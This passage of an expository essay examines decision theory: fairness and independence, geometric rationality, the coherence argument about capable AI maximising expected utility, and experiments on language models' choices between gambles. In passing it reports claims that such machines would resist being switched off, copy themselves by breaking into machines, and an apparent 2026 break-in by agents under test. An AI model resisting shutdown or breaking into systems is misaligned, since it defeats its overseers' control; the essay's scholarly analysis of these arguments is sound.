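The toss has an expected utility of 1, while simply choosing a child has a utility of 0.8. Once Abigail has won, giving her the treat is worth 1 and giving it to Benjamin is worth 0.5. Tossing again is worth at most 0.75, because half the time Benjamin would get the treat Abigail had already won. The mother therefore tosses once and keeps to the result, so the dealer can't charge her to prevent a second toss.

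Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, makes the corresponding change for a whole society. He includes the fairness of the procedure in the description of a social state, and shows that Diamond's criticism then no longer applies to a welfare function like Harsanyi's.

### Describing outcomes at will

The repair is convincing for the mother, but it would work just as well for anyone. For example, we can remove the cycle in the professor's preferences over three contracts by treating "the full professorship when I could have had the associate one" as a different outcome from "the full professorship when I could have had the assistant one", and splitting the other two contracts in the same way. This gives six outcomes, and we assign a utility of 1 to the three she chooses and 0 to the three she turns down.

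This recipe fits any set of choices, however foolish, so the conditions no longer exclude anything. It doesn't predict anything either, since each new set of options brings new outcomes whose utilities nobody knows until the agent has chosen. (A similar recipe, applied to an agent's entire history, makes any behaviour at all maximise some utility function.)

To limit how finely we divide outcomes, John Broome proposed in 1991 that we distinguish two outcomes if and only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic. But staying at home may be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, and it is not cowardly when the alternative is Rome. If it is rational to mind being a coward, the two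 ways of staying at home are different outcomes, and the preferences need not be cyclic.

The professor might try the same defence by saying that it is undignified to give up a title for a small rise in salary. This removes her cycle only if it is rational to care about that indignity. Broome's principle gives us the right question to ask her, but we cannot answer it from her preferences alone.

Gustafsson changes the principle slightly, treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The two versions differ if some outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality requires a preferential gap between them. No preference between them would then be rational, so Broome's version would count them as one outcome, which is absurd. Gustafsson argues that gaps are irrational, so on his view the case never arises. But he can't assume this when describing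 the outcomes, because his argument for completeness comes later.

His version can handle the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar, because the drinker can still tell neighbouring cups apart indirectly, by comparing each with the third. Rationality therefore doesn't require indifference between neighbouring cups. If it did, one lump would be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, so one lump would be the same outcome as three.

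### What is worth caring about

Both principles require a judgement about which differences are worth caring about, and many decision theorists had hoped to avoid such judgements. As Thoma explains, they usually take their subject to be instrumental rationality, which concerns the best means to an agent's ends and not the ends themselves. This idea is often traced to David Hume. On this view, some ends may be irrational, but working out which ones belongs to another subject. But without that other subject, we can't tell which outcomes are distinct, or therefore whether anyone has violated independence.

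Broome accepts this drawback. He argued in 1993 that requirements of rationality would have no force without some restriction on what an agent may rationally care about. Gustafsson also acknowledges that his restrictions depart from a purely formal theory.

His treatment of the mother depends heavily on the restrictions. He argues that *if* her preference for the toss is rational, fair and unfair distributions are different outcomes, so she doesn't violate independence. A critic who thinks the toss is an empty ritual can use the same principle to treat the outcomes as the same and conclude that she does. So we can't use independence to settle whether her preference is rational, because we have to settle that before we can apply it. The same is true of Allais's choices if the regret of losing a sure million is part of the outcome.

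Gustafsson relies on the same restrictions to charge that a resolute agent cares about a sunk cost. But the mother's sense of fairness also depends on the fact that Benjamin could have won, though he didn't. One can defend treating the two cases differently by saying that a child who never had a chance has a complaint against her, while nobody has a complaint against an agent that drops its own plan. That seems plausible, but it is a moral argument, and someone who values steadfastness could give a different one.

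A more modest approach would distinguish outcomes by what the agent cares about, provided there is evidence of this apart from the choices we want to explain. Suppose the mother is choosing between chocolate and vanilla for Abigail alone, and Abigail likes them equally. If the mother tosses coins to be fair, she has no reason to toss one here, but she does if she enjoys tossing them. With two children, a concern for fairness would also make her object to a two-headed coin, even if she didn't know which child it favoured. This approach lets the theory make predictions, though it doesn't show that a person who cares about strange things is irrational.

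### Gambles that nobody could face

Even if the outcomes include fairness, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the mother to rank every gamble over them. One such gamble yields "Abigail wins an even toss" with certainty, but a toss that Abigail is certain to win is not even. Another yields that outcome 90% of the time and "Benjamin wins an even toss" 10% of the time, which is also impossible. Savage's theorem had the same difficulty with the husband who bets on his wife's operation.

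Some of the numbers in the table correspond to choices she could face. The 0.8, for example, means that she is indifferent between picking a child outright and an 80% chance of being able to hold the toss, if otherwise the treat is spoiled and nobody gets it. But every gamble she could choose before the toss gives "Abigail wins an even toss" and "Benjamin wins an even toss" the same probability, so her choices determine only the average of the two utilities. Utilities of 1.2 and 0.8 would fit her choices as well as 1 and 1. Choices after the toss can't determine the separate utilities either, because by then one of the two outcomes is no longer possible.

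Gustafsson faces a version of this problem in the mountaineering example. His money pump against cyclic preferences needs a choice between each pair of outcomes, but nobody can choose between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". He answers that one may rationally care about the cowardice, but not about the list of alternatives. The relevant outcome is therefore "staying at home without being a coward", and he thinks someone could face a choice between that and mountaineering.

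A similar description may help the mother. "Abigail gets the treat and nobody has a fair complaint" can be certain, for instance if it is Abigail's turn. But this works only if the mother considers winning a toss and being next in turn equally good. If she cares about the chance itself, the description has to mention it, and the problem of impossible gambles returns.

### Giving each part a fair share

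Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, would keep the mother's preference and give up independence. He proposed a theory called geometric rationality in 2022, which *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* rebuilt step by step in 2025. On this theory, an agent may consist of several parts with different utility functions. These may be people in a group, one person's separate concerns, or the selves that person might turn out to be. The value of a gamble X is the geometric average of its expected utilities for the parts:

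V(X) = exp(Σ wᵢ × ln EUᵢ(X)),

where wᵢ is the weight of part i and the weights add up to 1. Since the exponential function always rises, the agent in effect maximises the average logarithm of its parts' expected utilities. An agent with only one part is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

To apply this to the treat, let each child have a weight of ½ and a utility of 1 with the treat and 0.1 without it.

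| | Abigail's expected utility | Benjamin's expected utility | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail gets it outright | 1 | 0.1 | −1.15 |
| Abigail has a one-in-four chance | 0.325 | 0.775 | −0.69 |
| Even toss | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.60 |

The even toss is best because the logarithm falls steeply as either child's prospects approach zero. If going without were worth 0 instead of 0.1, the best probability of giving each child the treat would equal that child's weight, so a child with a weight of 30% would get it 30% of the time.

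The rule ranks the toss above either result because it averages over the coin's results before taking logarithms. If it took the logarithm of each child's final utility first, every result would score ½ × ln 1 + ½ × ln 0.1 = −1.15, and so would the toss. A gambler who maximises the average logarithm of wealth also takes logarithms first, so the logarithm is that gambler's utility function and the gambler does not violate independence.

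Garrabrant's main example is a married couple choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job offer in California. He would like living there far more than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. Suppose the two have equal weight and the following utilities.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
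|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

If California isn't possible, Boston is worth √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 to the couple and Atlanta √(1 × 0.1) = 0.32, so they choose Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of an offer in California, where they will move if he gets it, and they must decide where to go if he doesn't. If they pick Atlanta, Alice's expected utility is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.82, for a value of 0.70. If they pick Boston, Alice's is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.88, for a value of 0.66. They choose Atlanta, because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference, which violates independence.

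Garrabrant says that if the offer falls through, the couple would still be content to go to Atlanta and would not pay to switch to Boston, because they care about what would have happened had Bob got the job. This is a form of resolute choice and needs the same defence. If Bob asks why he should give way now that California is out of reach, Alice can only point to the chance he had of going there.

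The couple could instead put the lost offer into the outcomes, as the mother did with the toss, but they would also have to include the chance Bob had of getting it. With the utilities above, Atlanta is the better alternative only if that chance was more than two in nine. If it had been 10%, they would choose Boston after the same disappointment. Including the chance would make the probability of an event that never happened part of the outcome, and the couple would again have to rank impossible gambles to apply the theorem.

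Another reply is that a couple has a decision procedure, not preferences, so violating independence does not make it irrational. Garrabrant asks why a person with several conflicting concerns should then count as having preferences. Critics can also say that Bob should insure Alice, so that the couple moves to Boston and he compensates her. Garrabrant agrees that if the two could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise their total utility at that rate. He chose the example of where to live because it is hard to compensate someone for such a large decision.

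The parts could also toss the coin before they become a single agent. Suppose two equally powerful programs consider merging, and one wants to turn most of the available matter into paperclips while the other wants to turn it into staples. A merged program that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the program with the other goal would refuse to merge. But they could agree to toss a coin and build a successor that has only the winner's goal. Each would get a fair chance, and the successor would satisfy independence. Alice and Bob could settle a single move this way, but if they let one toss decide every later choice, the loser would have no say for the rest of the marriage.

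## The claim that capable machines will maximise expected utility

An agent that prefers a coin toss between two prizes to either prize, or that cannot rank an egg against an album, has no utility function but may still choose sensibly. Since 2007, however, writers on AI safety have used a coherence argument to claim that highly capable machines will behave as if they had one.

1. An agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which leave it with less of something it cares about and no more of anything else.
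2. Sufficiently capable machines will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable machines will behave as though they maximise expected utility.

People who use the argument usually add a prediction about conduct, for instance that such machines will gather resources and resist being switched off.

### From vulnerabilities to predictions

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving AI systems will converge on a design from von Neumann's economic theory. He expected them to develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro (2008) applied the idea to a chess-playing robot, which he thought would resist being turned off and break into other machines to copy itself unless its designers took special precautions.

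An appendix to the 2007 paper derives expected utility from the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning ways of losing resources for nothing. *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith, 2008) summarises the derivation. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay to go round the cycle, and one that misprices gambles will lose money to a bookmaker. Suppose an agent values one prize at $10 and another at nothing, but pays $6 for an even chance of each. The bookmaker sells it the ticket, holds the draw and buys back the prize at the agent's own valuation. He pays out $5 on average, so his average gain is $1 a round.

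The agent may win any particular round, so the loss is not guaranteed. If the valuations are in money, some agents that maximise expected utility also fail the test. The agent in the first section that preferred $300,000 to an even chance of $1 million would sell that gamble for $300,000 and give up $200,000 on average, although its preferences meet all four conditions.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) gave the best-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In one of his examples, Alice trades fruit.

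| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| After trading 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After trading 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| After trading 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice could have kept 8 apples and 1 orange by not trading. If the two fruits have a fixed relative value for her, her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and her second only if it is worth at most 2. Yudkowsky claims that whenever no relative values fit an agent's trades, a different set of trades would have left it with more of some fruit and no less of any other. This can be proved if the agent would make each trade in any quantity, because some combination of its trades then loses fruit and gains none.

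The fruit example involves no uncertainty. For gambles, Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's problem. An agent prefers $1 million for certain (A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (B), but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin is tossed. The agent gets nothing on heads, and on tails it gets A or B, depending on a switch that starts at A. The agent pays a penny to move the switch to B before the toss, and after tails it pays another penny to move it back. But an agent that looks ahead knows it would move the switch back, so it leaves the switch at A and loses nothing. Gustafsson's money pumps charge the agent in advance so that this kind of foresight doesn't protect it.

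Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He also accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation to achieve. He predicts that a machine far more intelligent than we are would look consistent to us because we could not spot its remaining mistakes.

Philosophers such as Gustafsson use money pumps to argue that rational agents must meet the four conditions. The coherence argument is instead used to predict that capable agents will meet them. Whether this is true depends on how often a machine would face offers that exploit it, how much it would lose, and whether it could protect itself more easily than by changing its preferences.

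### What the cited theorems prove

In 2023, Thornley reviewed the results that writers on AI safety had called coherence theorems. He concluded that none of them shows that an agent can avoid dominated strategies only if it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser.

| Result | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four conditions on preferences between gambles | A utility function |
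| Savage | Conditions on preferences between acts | Probabilities and a utility function |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Conditions on preferences between propositions | Probabilities and desirabilities |
| Dutch book | No set of bets that guarantees a loss | Degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability |
| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief | Beliefs that one can rescale into probabilities |
| Complete class | A policy that no other policy dominates | Probabilities under which the policy is best |

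The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker assume conditions on preferences that the coherence argument needs to establish, and they do not involve dominated strategies. Cox's theorem is about beliefs alone. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences between prizes.

Thornley also found gaps in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro overlooks completeness, and so assumes that preferences without cycles must form a ranking. The preferences of the agent with the egg and the album have no cycles but don't form a complete ranking. The derivation also omits continuity, and its treatment of gambles draws on a 1987 paper by the economist Jerry Green, who assumed every condition except independence.

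Gustafsson's book appeared in 2022, after most of the writings Thornley criticises. Its money pumps rest on disputable premises, such as decision-tree separability, so they can't substitute for a theorem. Thornley adds that the money pumps for the other conditions depend on completeness, but the pump against cycles does not, so a machine with preferential gaps could still have reason to avoid cycles.

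### The complete class theorem

The best candidate for a coherence theorem is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument for expected utility. An agent must choose a policy, a rule for acting on what it observes, without knowing which of several states is actual. Each policy has a utility in each state. One policy dominates another if it is better in at least one state and worse in none.

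The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and basic policies, and the agent can also choose between policies at random. In that case, no policy dominates a given policy if and only if the given policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

Suppose a program manages a farm and must choose a crop before it knows whether the summer will be wet or dry.

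| | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Beans | 8 | 4 |
| Sunflowers | 0 | 10 |
| Maize | 3 | 6 |

Neither of the other crops dominates maize. But a fair coin toss between beans and sunflowers has an expected utility of 4 in a wet summer and 7 in a dry one, so the toss does. By the theorem, maize can't be the best choice at any probability of a wet summer. If that probability is p, the expected utilities are

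beans: 4 + 4p; sunflowers: 10 − 10p; maize: 6 − 3p.

Beans are best if p is above 3/7, and sunflowers are best if it is below. At exactly 3/7, beans and sunflowers each have an expected utility of about 5.7, and maize has about 4.7. If we raise the utilities of maize to 5 and 7, no mixture dominates it any more, and it is the best choice when p is between 3/8 and 1/2.

If one policy dominates another, it has the higher expected utility whenever every state has positive probability, so the dominated policy can't be best. For the converse, we can plot each policy as a point, with its wet utility on one axis and its dry utility on the other. The three crops and all mixtures of them fill a triangle. If nothing dominates a policy, no point of the triangle is at least as good on both axes and better on one, so we can draw a downward-sloping line through the policy's point with the whole triangle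 on or below it. The line's slope gives the ratio of the two probabilities.

The theorem supplies probabilities but applies only once the utilities are given, so it assumes that the agent can rank the results within each state. Suppose that in a wet summer one crop would earn the agent the egg and another would earn it the album. An agent that cannot rank those prizes has no utilities to assign to them.

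It also assumes that the agent values a coin toss by its average utility. Buchak's cautious agent, with r(p) = p², instead values the toss between beans and sunflowers at ¼ × 8 = 2 in a wet summer and 4 + ¼ × 6 = 5.5 in a dry one. Maize is worth 3 and 6, so this agent prefers it to the toss in both states. It can therefore plant maize without choosing an option that is dominated by its own standards, even though maize doesn't maximise expected utility at any probability of a wet summer. This choice counts as a mistake only if we already assume that the agent should average utilities.

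The probabilities can also differ from one problem to another. For example, each of the two usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem passes the theorem's test on its own, but no single probability fits both.

### Wider definitions and a toy theorem

Some critics think Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. The page *Coherence theorems* on Arbital, the website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, also counts results that map consistent decisions or beliefs onto a mathematical structure. By that definition, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem, but it still gives an agent no reason to meet the four conditions.

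One critic answered Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent would never lose money overall on a round trip between situations, even if it made each move at the worst price it would accept. If it would pay to move from x to y and from y to z, it must then demand payment to move from z to x. Otherwise it could pay for the first two moves, make the third for free, and end up back at x with less money.

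This theorem does start from the absence of exploitation, but it only rules out cycles. With the two utility functions we gave it earlier, the agent with the egg would want $20 to swap it for the album, and another $20 to swap back. No dealer can profit by trading back and forth with this agent, yet it has no single utility function. The critic also pointed out that summaries of theorems in ordinary English always leave out some assumptions. That is a fair defence of a summary, but an argument that leaves out completeness skips the difficult part, because completeness is the assumption in dispute.

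John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a result that involves no dealer or trades. At each time, their agent chooses an action, which together with its current state determines its next state. The agent cares only about which state it is in at a final time T. They ask which policies could be optimal for some assignment of values to the final states, excluding the trivial case in which all final states are equally good.

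The proof works backward from T. The value of a state s at time t is the value of the best state it can lead to:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over the states s′ reachable from s.

Suppose an agent can move to A or B from either of two states, and its policy picks A in one and B in the other. The policy can be optimal only if A and B have equal value at that time. The final states it reaches from A and B must then have equal value too. If enough of these equalities link together, all final states must be equally good, which makes the values trivial. Otherwise, we can group the final states that must be equal and rank the groups, since a cycle of choices between groups would have merged them. So a policy fits only trivial values exactly when its inconsistent choices link all the final states.

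An agent that could always move anywhere but never moves has such a policy. Staying put can be harmless. Suppose an agent has one choice left and always keeps the prize it holds.

- If it holds the egg, it can swap it for the album.
- If it holds the album, it can swap it for the egg, with or without a dollar.
- If it holds the egg and a dollar, it can swap them for the album or the egg alone.

If the agent won't trade the egg for the album or the album for the egg, a utility function that fits its choices must give the two equal value. If it also won't trade in either direction between the album and the egg with the dollar, those two must have equal value as well. All three options then have the same value, although the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. But it never had the chance to add the dollar to the egg, so it has not turned down anything it prefers.

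The agent does lose something if we judge its policy before it knows which prize it will hold. Suppose it has an even chance of holding the egg or the album. If it planned to swap the egg for the album, and the album for the egg and the dollar, it would have an even chance of ending up with the egg and the dollar, or the album. That is better than an even chance of the egg or the album. So the toy theorem does identify a kind of waste here, but only for an agent, or a designer, that compares whole policies in advance.

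Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it includes no uncertainty. The proof would fail if the agent didn't know its current state. So the theorem can't show that an agent maximises *expected* utility, and it doesn't apply to Allais's or Ellsberg's choices. The agent also has no memory beyond its current state. To follow Thornley's rule against taking something worse than an option it has refused, it would need to store the refused options in the state. Having the album after refusing one set of options would then be a different final state from having it after refusing another, and choices that look inconsistent might no longer be inconsistent.

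### A utility function for twitching

The toy theorem rules out some policies only because it assumes the agent cares about nothing before the final time. If every earlier step could have its own reward, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the computer scientist Rohin Shah used this point to argue that having a utility function does not imply pursuing goals.

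Suppose a creature only twitches, to the left or the right, and over three seconds it twitches left, right, right. Give that history a utility of 1 and each of the other seven possible histories a utility of 0. The creature has then done the best it could. For any agent, let a(h) be what it does after h, the whole history of the world so far. We can define

u(complete history) = 1 if the agent did a(h) at every point, and 0 otherwise.

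The agent gets a utility of 1 if it acts as it in fact does, and 0 if it ever acts differently, however chance events turn out. It therefore maximises expected utility.

We can write down this function only if we already know what the agent does. After three twitches, a function that rewards a fourth twitch to the left fits the evidence as well as one that rewards a fourth twitch to the right. The twitching creature also doesn't gather resources or resist being switched off. So even if we knew a machine would maximise expected utility, we could not infer that it would have Omohundro's drives without also knowing something about what its utility depends on.

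Wentworth and Lorell accept that any behaviour maximises something, but reply that coherence concerns utility over particular things, typically those far in the future. A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that this assumes the important part, and asked why a superintelligent machine should have a utility function of that restricted kind.

Restricting utility to states of the world at a single moment would also be too tight, because a traveller who pays to visit Paris and then pays to come home would seem to have wasted her money. Utility over whole histories allows for her trip, but it also allows for the twitching. A useful restriction has to lie between these two, and choosing one means predicting what machines will care about.

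### Pressure from inside the agent

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between consistency and goals. Katja Grace proposes such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas a forecast is about what is likely. She also distinguishes an agent whose behaviour fits some utility function from one whose actual preferences are consistent.

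Her analogy is two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't move because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off. Similarly, a twitching creature may have preferences that its twitching frustrates. If it can notice this and change itself, it will stop twitching, even though a utility function fitted all its past behaviour.

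In another of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes the upgrade was for. Some utility function fits this sequence too. But if the program really wants a good membership and low costs, and weighs them differently each time, then both the program and its makers have a reason to change its behaviour.

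Grace expects such repairs to change an agent's preferences only slightly. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less, and so pursue its original aims more effectively.

This is convincing for fluctuating exchange rates, because they waste the agent's own resources. It is less convincing for preferential gaps, since an agent can keep those gaps and avoid waste by remembering what it has refused. Grace herself doubts that an inconsistent creature must want to reform by its own standards. The professor with the three contracts, for example, liked every trade she made. The argument also works only if something inside the machine counts as a preference. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* limits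 the arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

### Training, competition and self-modification

Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. She points out that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but that machines may be much easier to change. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales goes further and rejects the coherence argument as it stands. He thinks a machine would probably lose more than it gained by avoiding every possible money pump.

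An agent with cyclic preferences loses nothing to exploitation unless someone knows about the cycle, wants to use it and controls the goods involved. Even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can lose money to liars, or to traders who know the stock market better. Developers might therefore do better to teach a machine about markets than to make its preferences fully consistent. Full consistency also takes a great deal of computation, so Bales expects machines to approximate it at best, mainly in situations they often meet.

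Training seems to put the most direct pressure on machines to maximise expected utility, and this pressure doesn't depend on money pumps. If developers keep the changes that raise a program's average score, they select for programs that maximise expected score. Buchak's cautious agent, which took a dull job worth 4 over a start-up worth 4.01 on average, would score slightly lower on average than a program that took the risk. But this selection covers only what the developers score, in situations like those in training. A program could lack any ranking between two results that earn the same score, and training would not push it to form one.

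Competition might do the same more slowly. Smith argued that evolution removes exploitable organisms, and that societies whose collective choices don't maximise a utility function should die out too. Bales offers company boards as a counterexample. Many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every director's own ranking is transitive. Yet boards have survived in competitive markets, so either hardly anyone exploits the cycles or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses. He also cites observations that many animals come closer to meeting the conditions than people do. A more intelligent agent draws finer distinctions, so its preferences may have more ways to conflict. He regards both points as only suggestive.

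Omohundro originally hoped that machines would repair themselves. But repair has a drawback for an agent with cyclic preferences. If the professor built a successor with a transitive ranking, the successor would have to lack at least one of her preferences. For example, if it preferred the full professorship to the assistant one, it would pay to exchange the assistant post for the full one. The professor prefers the assistant post, so by her standards the successor would be paying to make things worse. Bales concludes that it is unclear whether machines would modify themselves in this way.

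He accepts a weaker claim, that the danger of exploitation will push capable machines somewhat closer to maximising expected utility than they would otherwise be. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model a machine's behaviour. But because any behaviour fits some utility function, he thinks the model is informative only if we can say what kinds of utility function machines are likely to have. Studying current training methods might provide evidence about this.

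In 2026, the dispute resumed in comments on Shah's post. One commenter argued that reinforcement learning in almost any environment that grades later outcomes would eliminate strong preferences for particular histories and strategies that run in circles. The commenter cited a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that July, carried out by agents that OpenAI was testing and investigated by the evaluation organisation METR. A reply agreed that training can make machines care about outcomes, but insisted that this is a separate premise, which the coherence argument needs but doesn't supply.

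Developers now train systems on long tasks and grade the results, which makes that premise more plausible than in 2018. But an agent can pursue an outcome persistently without meeting all four conditions. An agent that makes Allais's choices, or does not rank some outcomes against each other, could plan a break-in just as well. The incident is evidence that machines pursue goals, but not that they maximise expected utility. Someone could test whether they do by offering them gambles.

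## Language models choosing between gambles

In 2023 and 2024, most experiments on the choices of large language models used narrow tasks, such as allocating a budget. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, covered a much wider range with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They always presented each pair in both orders, and in most experiments they asked each question ten times. They tested more than 20 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

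### Fitting utilities to the answers

A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Two outcomes with equal means split the choices evenly. If the difference between the means equals the square root in the formula, the better outcome gets 84% of them.

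These utilities predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately. Cycles also became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest. Answering at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight ways to answer three pairwise questions form a cycle. However, many random triples contain outcomes that are easy to rank, such as a kayak and an asteroid. The professor's three contracts formed a cycle because a higher salary came with a lower title, and random triples may seldom involve such a tradeoff.

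Counting cycles matters because a fitted curve can hide them. Suppose a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each 70% of the time. The formula always predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will be chosen more than half the time, so it can't reproduce this pattern. If the variances are equal, the best fit gives all three outcomes the same mean, which makes the cycle look like indifference.

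To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list of options and fitted a utility to each. If $0 has a utility of −1 and $100 has a utility of 0.6, a gamble with an even chance of each should have a utility of −0.2. The average difference between the fitted and expected utilities of gambles was smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects.

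A model could do well on such gambles because it knows the textbook formula. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by testing gambles that state no probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the average utility of wins by individual candidates. The error again fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of about −0.68. This result is harder to explain as arithmetic on stated probabilities, but a model could also do fairly well by giving similar scores to similar descriptions, since every Democratic candidate's victory resembles "a Democrat wins".

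A small average error also doesn't establish that a model satisfies the independence axiom. People who show the Allais pattern reverse their preference between two gambles when a part common to both changes. A model could do the same even if its utilities for most gambles were close to the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the outcomes. Detecting such reversals requires pairs of gambles constructed like Allais's.

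### What an even split means

An agent that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues used the confidence of a model's answers as a proxy for completeness, and found that larger models were more confident. But even GPT-4o sometimes answered "A" regardless of which option came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did the same with "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference.

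In the paper's example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. These answers fit an agent that is indifferent between the car and exactly $3,000, but also one that can't rank the car against any sum between, say, $1,500 and $8,000.

| Sum offered instead of the car | Indifferent at $3,000 | Gap from $1,500 to $8,000 |
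|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Even split | Even split |
| $3,100 | Money | Even split |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

A sweetening test, which adds $100 to the $3,000, would distinguish the two agents, as the third row shows. The experimenter should also check that the agent prefers $3,100 to $3,000, in case it ignores small sums. The changes of $2,000 and $7,000 in GPT-4o's case were too large to distinguish the two agents.

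Even then, an agent that is merely unsure of the car's value might hardly respond to $100. The random-utility model would give the car a large variance for both this agent and the one with a gap. An experimenter could tell them apart by letting the agent answer that it can't rank the options, or by checking whether it uses its earlier refusals to avoid a worse result, as Thornley's rule requires.

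Mazeika and colleagues support their interpretation by showing that utilities predict a model's other choices better when its answers are averaged over both orders. This is good evidence that answering "A" in both orders doesn't express a preference for the first option. It doesn't favour indifference over a gap in the model's preferences, because averaging would turn either into a 50–50 split.

### Testing the four conditions

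*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests each condition separately. It compares models that write out their reasoning before answering with models that answer immediately. The models come from several families, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3.

| Condition | Choices offered | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same pair in both orders | The preferred option changes with the order, or the model declines to compare |
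| Transitivity | Every pair from three options, some about money and some about morals | The answers form a cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or $30 with probability p and otherwise $10 | The model switches more than once as p rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points |
| Independence | Two gambles, then the same two mixed with a third | The preference reverses |

Models that reasoned before answering met the requirements for consistent preferences more often. Tak and colleagues conclude that models that don't reason first often fail even basic requirements, so economists should not treat their answers as those of a rational agent.

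However, some agents that violate the conditions would pass these tests. For example, an agent that won't accept any risk of ending up with $10 takes the sure $20 at every probability below 100% and the gamble at 100%. It passes because it switches only once, although it violates continuity in the same way as the candy agent.

The sample question for independence is also too easy. It offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers $30 to $20 should choose the first. Buchak's cautious agent would too, even though it makes the Allais choices, which violate independence. A harder test would offer a choice between a safe prize and a larger but riskier one, then repeat the choice with the same third gamble mixed into both options.

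The sample prompts for continuity and independence also tell the model to maximise its monetary gain. Tak and colleagues added this instruction so that they would know in advance how the model should rank the gambles. A model that passes has therefore shown that it can pursue a goal it was given. This ability is useful in an assistant, but it is little evidence of what the model would prefer without the instruction.

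Their method of generating answers may also hide some inconsistency. At each step they took the model's most probable next word instead of sampling, so a model that would answer "A" 51% of the time with sampling answers "A" every time.

### Expected value without instructions

In a further experiment, Tak and colleagues did not tell the models what to maximise. Each model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was between 15% less and 15% more than that sum. When the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reasoned first, it switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at the point where their average values were equal. Its fitted utility was nearly linear in money, and it weighted probabilities close to their stated values. Without reasoning, models often responded only weakly to the difference in average value.

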